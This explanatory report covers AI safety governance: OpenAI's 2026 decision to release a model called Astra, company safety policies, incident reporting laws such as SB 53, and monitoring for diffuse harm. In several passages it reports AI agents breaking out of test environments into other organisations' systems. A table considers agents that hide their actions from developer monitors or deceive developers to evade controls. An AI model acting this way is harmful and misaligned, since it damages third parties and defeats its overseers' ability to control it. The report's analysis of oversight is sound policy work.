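- On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.
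- On August 18, OpenAI said that it would revise the framework.
- On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as Critical, using essentially the 2025 definition, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- On September 3, OpenAI released it, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

OpenAI did give new evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with the usual safeguards off, the predecessor went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also delayed training and accepted monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, which shows that the process could lead to stricter rules.

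The weakness is that OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate only when it had a model waiting, even though its definition of danger stayed fixed. It also let some smaller-scale work continue. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by September. Even so, the people who decided which safeguards were sufficient worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

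### What keeps a limit where it was

Thresholds written in advance had some effect at both companies. Anthropic says its ASL-3 requirements led it to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI says its definition of Critical led it to slow down in August 2026. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are modest evidence. The cases also suggest that a policy needs to specify what happens when a threshold is crossed. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards, and each company had the most room to adjust in these areas. More detail would make the policies more rigid, however, and early drafters may choose the wrong test or require a safeguard that later proves useless.

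A fixed reference year prevents each new model from looking harmless beside the last one. To judge whether a model helps a novice make known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, it compares the pace of research with the pace in 2024. The previous section's arithmetic supports this method, but nobody has shown that using it makes AI companies act sooner. The method also gets harder to apply over time. By 2030, few volunteers will remember how to work with only the tools of 2021, and nobody can rerun the research of 2024.

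Public records take little effort to keep, and they make the other checks possible. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and logs the differences. As of May 2026, its policy page offered marked-up comparisons for four of seven revisions, but not for the February rewrite, the largest. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been nearly unreadable, but a table of the promises it dropped or weakened would have been readable. Outsiders can also keep records. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated versions of company pages, and in August it logged that OpenAI's safety page had replaced the 2025 framework with newer material among its featured resources. Records help critics damage a company's reputation over a change, but they can't stop the change, and the reaction to Anthropic's rewrite did not reverse it. If companies published drafts some weeks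 ahead, critics could object before the changes took effect.

Outside reviewers can get used to a company's standards as easily as its staff do, which is the case for rotating them. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But version 3.0 requires outside review only for highly capable models whose public report leaves out important information, and in February 2026 none of Anthropic's models met that condition. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with four outside organisations, announced in November, that includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

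METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's systems after OpenAI had made its own repairs, which is direct evidence that outsiders find things companies miss. There is less evidence for rotating the outside teams, and the case for it rests mainly on what psychologists know about shifting baselines. Rotation would also be expensive, because each new team needs months to learn the systems. Few organisations have the skills to do the work, and every extra person with access is a security risk.

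Protected dissent relies on people who already know the systems. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient for reports, forbids retaliation and doesn't let non-disparagement agreements block safety concerns. Its board receives a summary every quarter. But the company may choose whether to tell the public about a serious breach, so outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger and the launch went ahead, so dissent probably needs to reach someone with the authority to stop a decision and no stake in the schedule. Dissent also depends on access to information. Weaker dissent is the main drawback of showing unredacted reports to fewer staff, but wider access increases the risk of leaks.

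The last safeguard is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax a limit. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. AI companies have partly accepted the opposite principle, that whoever wants to proceed must show it is safe. Since 2024, Anthropic has required a positive argument that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

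But these rules apply to models, not to changes in the rules. Anthropic's board approves policy changes after consulting the Trust, but the policy sets no standard of evidence for loosening a limit. OpenAI comes closer to setting one in its clause on rivals, which allows weaker safeguards only after the company judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Under a general burden of proof, Anthropic could still have moved to six-month tests by showing that they caught dangerous abilities more often than rushed three-month ones. It would have struggled to justify weakening the pause commitment, because its evidence was about competition. The main drawback of the principle is that, if Anthropic is right that a lone pause helps the least careful developers, a strict burden of proof could hold it to a promise that makes the world less safe. A regulator that applied the same burden to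 every developer would remove much of that problem, at least within its own borders.

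## How does incident reporting work, and does it make later harm less likely?

Anyone who wants to tighten or relax a safety limit needs evidence of what AI systems do in ordinary use, and incident reports are one of the main ways to collect it.

### Following one report

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. A pharmacist spots the omission before the patient gets the drug. Turning this near miss into safer treatment for other patients takes six steps: detection, triage, submission, investigation, a shared lesson and a check.

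The pharmacist detected the problem. The company that makes the tool may not have noticed it, because a fluent summary with one line missing looks much like any other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper adds that companies may be unable to detect some incidents at all, especially those with diffuse effects, and must then rely entirely on the people affected to detect them.

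Someone then triages the fault, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. AI faults have no standard severity scale, so one hospital might log the missing allergy as a serious fault and another as a clerical error. After triage, the hospital reports the fault to the supplier, a regulator or both.

Investigators need the patient record that the tool read, the version of the software, any recent changes to it and the checks that staff were meant to make. This requires storing sensitive patient data, which is a real drawback. Investigators might find that an update made the tool read only the last ten years of each record, so its summaries left out older allergies. The supplier could then correct the update, and the regulator could warn every other hospital that uses the tool. Finally, someone has to test whether the summaries now include older allergies.

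A failure at any step breaks the feedback cycle. If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of incidents (0.8⁶) lead to a repair that someone has checked. Even if the submission step never failed, this would rise only to 33%, because the other five steps would still fail as often. A government that measures success by the number of reports it receives could therefore be improving only a small part of the process.

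### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. The table applies these choices to two very different systems: the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, and SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

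| Choice | Main options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, to NASA | Developers must report and the public may, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
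| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the state; the public has no right to see reports |
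| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Safety alerts and a public database without names | A yearly summary; officials may pass reports to other agencies |

The row on how far the danger got separates hazards, situations, near misses and harm events, a distinction that matters when risk builds up slowly. A summarising tool that drops old allergies is a hazard. It becomes what Wei and Heim call a situation when a hospital starts using it. The pharmacist's discovery is a near miss, and there is a harm event if a patient takes the drug. A reporting system that accepts only harm events does not record the fault until that last stage.

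The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in designing it. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report their mistakes. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. SB 53 partly combines the two goals. Reports go to an emergency agency, which makes it look like a system for learning, but the state's Attorney General can also handle them and can sue developers that break the law.

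### Confidential or public?

The aviation incident reporting system grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then wanted pilots to report such events, but they had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore handed the system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim call the system the "gold standard" for voluntary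 reporting to a body that isn't a regulator, and they credit NASA's independence with winning pilots' trust.

Public reports put more pressure on companies, because customers can avoid a dangerous product, and journalists and legislators can ask why a company hasn't fixed it. Wei and Heim write that letting the public report to regulators has improved product safety, but they support this with a single study from 2004. Public databases of AI incidents already exist, including the AI Incident Database, which collects alleged cases from volunteers. According to Wei and Heim, these databases often lack the information that people need to learn from an incident. For example, a news story about a chatbot rarely includes the logs that an investigator would want. Wei and Heim also write that industry contributes little to these databases.

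A reporting system can get some of both benefits by hiding who reported an incident and publishing what happened, as NASA does. This works well in aviation because thousands of pilots could have written any given report. It would work less well for the developers of the most capable AI models, because there are so few that a detailed account of an incident could identify the company even without its name. Hospitals, schools and employers that use AI are numerous enough to have the protection pilots have, and slow harm is also most likely to appear there.

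Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model for diffuse harm than aviation incident reporting. A plane crash happens in one place, usually with trained witnesses, but a pesticide can harm farm workers, their neighbours and people who eat the crop. American reporting on pesticides therefore draws on doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, hospitals and several government departments. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting for AI. The drawback is that someone has to combine reports from many systems and recognise when two describe the same event.

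### Evidence of more reports and evidence of less harm

It is much easier to show that a reporting system attracts reports than that it prevents harm. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. This high coverage depends partly on having several sources, since air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports. But the estimate doesn't show whether the collisions have become less common.

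*AI incident reporting*, a regulatory review on the EA Forum, makes the stronger claim that NASA's confidential system drastically reduced the fatality rate in American aviation when it began in 1976. This is hard to establish because flying had already been getting safer for decades. The Virginia crash also led the FAA to require devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which would have reduced accidents of this kind even without incident reports. And because the reporting system covered the whole country at once, it can't be tested by comparing similar American airlines with and without it.

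One case from medicine shows the link between reports and harm more clearly. In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By early July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a dangerous blockage of the bowel. That month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Researchers then compared infants with and without the blockage, and estimated one extra case for roughly every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. Companies later tested each new rotavirus vaccine on more than 60,000 infants, partly to look for this side effect.

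This was a complete feedback cycle, and it almost certainly prevented serious illness in some infants. But the conditions were unusually good. The blockage was sudden and easy to recognise, health officials knew roughly how many doses doctors could have given, and a single decision could stop further harm. An AI tool that slightly worsens thousands of decisions offers none of these advantages. Stopping also had a downside, since rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, and a replacement took years to arrive.

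There is good evidence that reporting has prevented particular harms, but much weaker evidence that it lowers an industry's overall rate of harm. Model 1 assumed a 20% cut per cycle, and neither aviation nor medicine provides a figure for this.

### What the law requires

Four legal duties to report incidents are most relevant to advanced AI. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes the amended New York law.

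| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National regulators | Not covered | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
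| EU, Article 55 | A serious incident, defined as for Article 73 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not covered | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm on a catastrophic scale; some deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a police or safety agency in 24-hour cases | Only some deception | Since January 1, 2026 |
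| New York, RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a police or safety agency in 24-hour cases | Only some deception | From January 1, 2027 |

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's and starts earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a company in New York must report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only when one definitely has. A company therefore can't easily delay a New York report by keeping its investigation open.

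*Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, that would override state incident-reporting laws, including California's and New York's.

None of the four duties would require a report of the missing allergy, because the pharmacist caught it. If the patient had taken the drug and become seriously ill, Article 73 would apply once in force, provided that the tool counted as high-risk. SB 53 would probably still not apply, because a line missing from a summary is unlikely to count as a loss of control. Article 73 also covers violations of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination in hiring, which makes it the most useful of the four for harm that builds up through ordinary decisions, although it will be the last to take effect.

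### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, provided the first real test of SB 53's definition. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as described earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic's models also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. The California governor's November announcement, published in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents of this type.

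Most of the intrusions probably fell outside SB 53, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or after developers lose control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. None of the intrusions is known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale.

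Finally, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this requirement when it describes the law as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Deceiving an outside victim does not count. The next table applies these conditions to five simplified cases. The first two resemble incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, and the other three are hypothetical.

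| Case | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| An agent leaves a test and breaks into another company's systems, and nobody is hurt | Probably not, unless it also deceived its developer |
| A model uses a configuration error to reach the internet | Probably not, because using an error is not clearly deception |
| An agent hides its actions from its developer's monitors during ordinary work | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
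| An agent hides its actions in a test of whether it would do so | No |
| An agent outside its developer's control disrupts a hospital, and a patient is injured | Yes |

These answers depend on details that companies may not have published and on terms that no court is known to have interpreted. Legislators had considered a wider definition of a reportable incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury to the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Without it, an agent loose in another company's network would have been much easier to class as reportable.

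An intrusion that hurts nobody is a warning that a much worse one could happen, but under the present definition the state may not hear of any until one causes harm. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November his expert panel proposed wider reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI supports part of this change. It wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

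### What the first year shows

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments can do harm by acting before they understand AI, and also by waiting, so the law lets companies manage their own risks, requires them to disclose how they do it and allows officials to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They count the triage of that information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

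The analysis is well informed but not fully independent, since one of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't yet judge the law by its results. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office does not have to produce its first summary until 2027. That summary will combine incidents and leave out companies' names. New York's first summary is not due until 2028. The public learned about the agent incidents largely from the companies' own disclosures and from outside investigators, so outsiders can't tell much from them about whether the reporting duty works. The state may have learned more, because SB 53 also requires large developers to send it regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

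A wider definition would help with agents that escape control, but much less with accumulative risk. SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if it arises from "a single incident", so harm that adds up over many small incidents does not qualify. The November proposals also cover only catastrophic risk, leaving out job loss, discrimination and harm to children's mental health. According to the proposals, licensed auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will find it easier to test for other harms later.

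Even databases with broader aims can define incidents in a way that excludes slow harm. The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI controversies, defines an incident as a "sudden" event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also accepts a "series of events", which could cover repeated cases of a tool giving slightly worse advice to thousands of people. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, or how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people. And if doctors slowly lose the ability to diagnose without AI, there may be no event to report under either definition.

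### Missing reports, legal risk and full inboxes

Under-reporting is the most basic weakness. A Stanford University group that tracks openness in the AI industry found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). That was before SB 53 took effect, but other industries have struggled even with established reporting systems. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff often didn't recognise an event as reportable, which is likely to be a bigger problem with AI because its errors can look like ordinary work.

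When people report only a small share of incidents, a change in that share can hide the real trend. Suppose an AI product causes 1,000 harmful events in one year and users report 14% of them, or 140. The next year, the product causes 800 harmful events, but a publicity campaign doubles the reporting rate to 28%. The regulator now receives 224 reports, 60% more than the year before, even though the number of harmful events fell by 20%.

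The law can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its models less will discover and report fewer incidents. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would address this. Employees can report some of the incidents that would otherwise go unreported, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

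Companies also have reason to fear that reporting an incident will lead to a lawsuit. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the governor's panel recommended more reporting. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, which exceeds $500 million. If a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine, a company that expects to keep the incident secret may prefer to risk the fine.

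Complete immunity would remove this fear, but also a reason to prevent harm. It would probably be better to stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the company responsible for what happened. Similarly, pilots can report a mistake without an automatic penalty but cannot use a report to excuse a crime.

A wider definition also brings in more reports that don't matter. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 are important, and has five reviewers who each work 1,750 hours. If a proper review takes two hours, they can review 4,375 reports, and choosing at random they will find about 44 of the important ones. Now suppose they first spend 15 minutes sorting each report. They have time for only 3,125 full reviews, but if sorting puts nine in ten of the important reports among those 3,125, they will find 90. These figures are invented, but they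 show why sorting can help more than adding staff. However, reviewers who see the same minor fault every week may come to treat it as normal, as NASA's engineers did with foam striking the space shuttle.

The most serious objection is that a report changes nothing unless someone acts on it. This can happen even in aviation, which has the best-known reporting system in the world. Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Panel Looks at Airport Near-Misses* cites a New York Times count of more than 300 near misses involving commercial aircraft in the United States over twelve months. On January 29, 2025, after that article appeared, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years.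 The FAA closed the helicopter route after the collision.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review AI developers' incident reports, but a state audit found that the Office had never finished its reviews of past disasters on time, according to LAist. In two wildfires in 2017, officials had sent evacuation messages only in English to areas where many people did not speak it well. The auditors argued that faster reviews could have led Butte County to change its emergency preparations before the Camp Fire a year later. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Office to review incident reports, and it doesn't require the Office to investigate the cause of an incident or warn other companies. Cutting the companies' reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours will achieve little if the Office then takes months to read the reports.

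## How can monitoring detect harm that never appears as a single incident?

Even if everyone reported every AI incident promptly, some harm would go unnoticed. People report events that stand out, such as an allergy missing from a medical record or a break-in. If a product makes a common problem somewhat more common, each case looks like one that would have happened anyway. To find this kind of harm, someone has to compare how often the problem occurs across large groups of people.

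### What reports missed about Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx is probably the clearest example. Merck sold it from 1999 until September 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told the Senate that millions of people would take the drug and heart attacks are common, so even a small increase in risk could seriously harm tens of thousands.

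HealthDay reports that Graham put the chance of a heart attack for a man aged 65 to 74 at one in 50 per year. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one heart attack a year. If all 50 took a drug that raised the risk by half, the doctor would expect three heart attacks in two years instead of two, and could hardly notice the difference. Among a million such men, the same drug would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

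Voluntary reports revealed the RotaShield vaccine's risk of blocked bowels because the condition is rare in infants. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends using healthcare databases for illnesses that are already common, such as heart disease and cancer.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed when voluntary reports and health records could each have revealed the link between Vioxx and heart attacks. In the World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports, the link passed the usual threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. About 93% of the heart attacks in those reports had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the publicity.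 In health records covering 30 million Europeans, a strong link was visible by the third quarter of 2000.

This comparison probably makes the health records look better than they should. The method did not correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and people who didn't. The search terms listed for the voluntary reports also leave out "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed earlier warnings in those reports.

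In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on patient records from British doctors. One method compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier, so fixed differences between patients could not distort the result. This method detected the harm with two years of data, while a comparison between different patients needed three. In both analyses, the researchers already knew which drug and which illnesses to examine. A regulator without that knowledge that checked 1,000 harmless drugs against 50 illnesses would run 50,000 tests, and if one in 20 gave a false alarm, it would have 2,500 to investigate.

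Graham's own study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. It identified 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for people taking Vioxx as for people taking its main competitor, celecoxib.

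Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Graham told the Senate that a report on the Kaiser study estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, a figure he considered very conservative. He estimated 88,000 to 139,000 in the United States, using the higher risks found in two of Merck's trials. His superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

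A Merck spokesman, quoted by the doctors' group PNHP, objected that nobody could reliably measure how many people had used Vioxx, or say that it had caused any particular person's heart attack. The second point is true, but it doesn't make the drug safe. If the odds were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on celecoxib, about 37% of the cases among Vioxx users (0.59 ÷ 1.59) would not have happened if they had taken celecoxib instead, though nobody could say which ones. With the study's margin of error, this share could be between 9% and 57%.

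Better detection alone might not have been enough. In 2000, a Merck trial had already found five times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, another painkiller. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The study of Kaiser records later found no support for this explanation, but it took nearly three years. The FDA added information about heart attacks to the label in 2002, but Graham said this had no effect on high-dose prescriptions.

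### Why raw counts mislead

Most of the available evidence on AI harm consists of news stories and voluntary reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) points out that the number of reports rises with how likely each use is to cause harm, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. The standard correction is to divide the number of reports by exposure, the amount of use.

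Suppose people use an AI tool four times as much in its second year, and press coverage makes them twice as likely to report its mistakes:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harmful errors | 200 | 600 |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 120 |
| Reports per million uses | 20 | 30 |
| Harmful errors per million uses | 200 | 150 |

The number of reports rises sixfold. Reports per use rise by 50%, even though each use has become 25% less likely to cause harm. To detect this decline, a regulator would also need to know what share of errors people report, which it rarely does.

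The falling rate could mislead someone worried about accumulative risk, because the tool caused three times as many harmful errors in the second year, and the total is what wears down a hospital or a court. A regulator therefore needs both the rate, to judge whether a product is getting safer, and the total, to judge how much damage society has to absorb.

Reporting delays also distort the figures. In the self-driving car data that Abraham and colleagues used, incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in reports, so the most recent months look safer than they were.

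### Six phases and two tests

Since exact rates are seldom available, Abraham and colleagues borrow an approach from public health. During an epidemic, officials often don't know the true number of infections, but they can still judge whether a disease is emerging, spreading or settling down. The proposed phases for AI harm are:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody has looked.
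2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate stays high.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work well, though some risk remains.

Officials might only keep watch over a harm in the first two phases, but investigate immediately in the third and fourth.

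Self-driving cars allowed a proper test, because California requires companies to report collisions within ten days and to state how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on the news, and used statistical rules to assign each month to a phase. They then did the same with California's mandatory reports. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. The news-based data also missed three of the five turning points in the official record. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives span only 74, so the exact percentages need some caution.)

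The number of incidents stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. But a decline of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it doesn't show that the cars became safer.

Because the models could not determine the phase, Abraham and colleagues read the individual reports and used their knowledge of the industry to identify when the company Cruise expanded in California in 2022 and when it left the market in 2023. They conclude that experts informed by models can make judgements that models alone cannot support. The evidence that experts can do this is weaker than the evidence that models alone cannot, because the same team had access to the official record. The experts also found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Asking outside experts who had not seen the official record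 would be a better test.

The second case was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so the study estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the website GitHub. It used Google searches to adjust for media attention. After these corrections, risk rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw numbers, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

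This result held when the researchers changed their models' settings, but that doesn't fix the problem that bookmarks are a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make. The final label also depended on human judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes were classed as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because nothing had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

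The two cases differ most in who could respond. Uber suspended its self-driving tests immediately after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can withdraw deepfake software that thousands of people have already copied. When harm is diffuse, good monitoring may identify a problem that no single organisation can fix.

### What people can monitor after release

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate. Five sources could supply the evidence, and each leaves out something important:

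| Source | Who holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data published by developers | AI companies | What people use a model for, and how this changes | What happened after the conversation; use of other companies' models |
| Deployer logs | Hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI | What the AI recommended and whether staff changed it | Whether the final decision was right; staff use of personal accounts |
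| Registers of high-stakes uses | Governments and public bodies | Where AI takes part in important decisions | How much staff rely on it; unregistered use |
| Surveys | Statistical offices and researchers | Habits, trust and skills, including those of people who don't use AI | Changes that people don't notice in themselves |
| Linked administrative records | Health, tax and education authorities | What happened to whole populations | Whom AI affected, unless someone recorded its use |

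Developers can see a lot of activity but often don't know what it leads to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of around 200 outside experts for the US standards agency NIST. Developers may not know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them, which contracts or privacy law may prevent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the gap between collecting usage data and understanding the effects of that use as a key challenge. Rao and colleagues' report excludes social indicators and wider economic trends, where slow harm would often appear first.

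Registers depend on the information organisations put in them. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) examines what agencies disclose about their AI use, including whether it can significantly affect the public without human review. An agency can disclose this accurately and still not know how carefully its staff check the results. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) uses a more indirect method, looking for signs of AI writing in published government documents. This could reveal use that no register mentions, but it doesn't show whether AI influenced the decisions described, because a minister may decide a policy alone and ask a chatbot only to draft the announcement.

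Surveys can cover what logs miss, but small changes in the questions can create false trends. The World Internet Conference cites EU figures in which business use of AI rose between 2023 and 2025, and notes that the 2025 survey added a category for generating images, video and audio. Some of the increase could come from the new category.

Linking records of AI use to records of outcomes would be the closest equivalent to the data that revealed the harm from Vioxx. In some European databases, researchers could match a person's prescriptions with their hospital diagnoses. For AI, the outcome data often exists, because governments already record diagnoses, exam results, benefit appeals and unemployment. But there is no equivalent of a prescription record for chatbot use. If public bodies recorded when each office or hospital adopted an AI tool, researchers could compare early adopters with later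 ones. Measurements from before adoption would also provide the fixed reference year that earlier sections recommend.

To detect harm that never appears as a single incident, researchers would have to combine data from many places. Suppose an AI tool raises the share of wrong decisions from 5% to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 31,000 decisions made with the tool and as many made without it. A hospital that makes 3,000 decisions a year with the tool would take about ten years to reach 31,000. Twenty such hospitals together would take about six months.

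National totals can give a rougher warning when nobody has linked the records. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on the market and closely tracked prescriptions for Vioxx and celecoxib, while stays for appendicitis and pneumonia showed no such pattern. Other changes in the same years could still explain part of the rise. This would be a bigger problem with AI because people are adopting it for many purposes at once.

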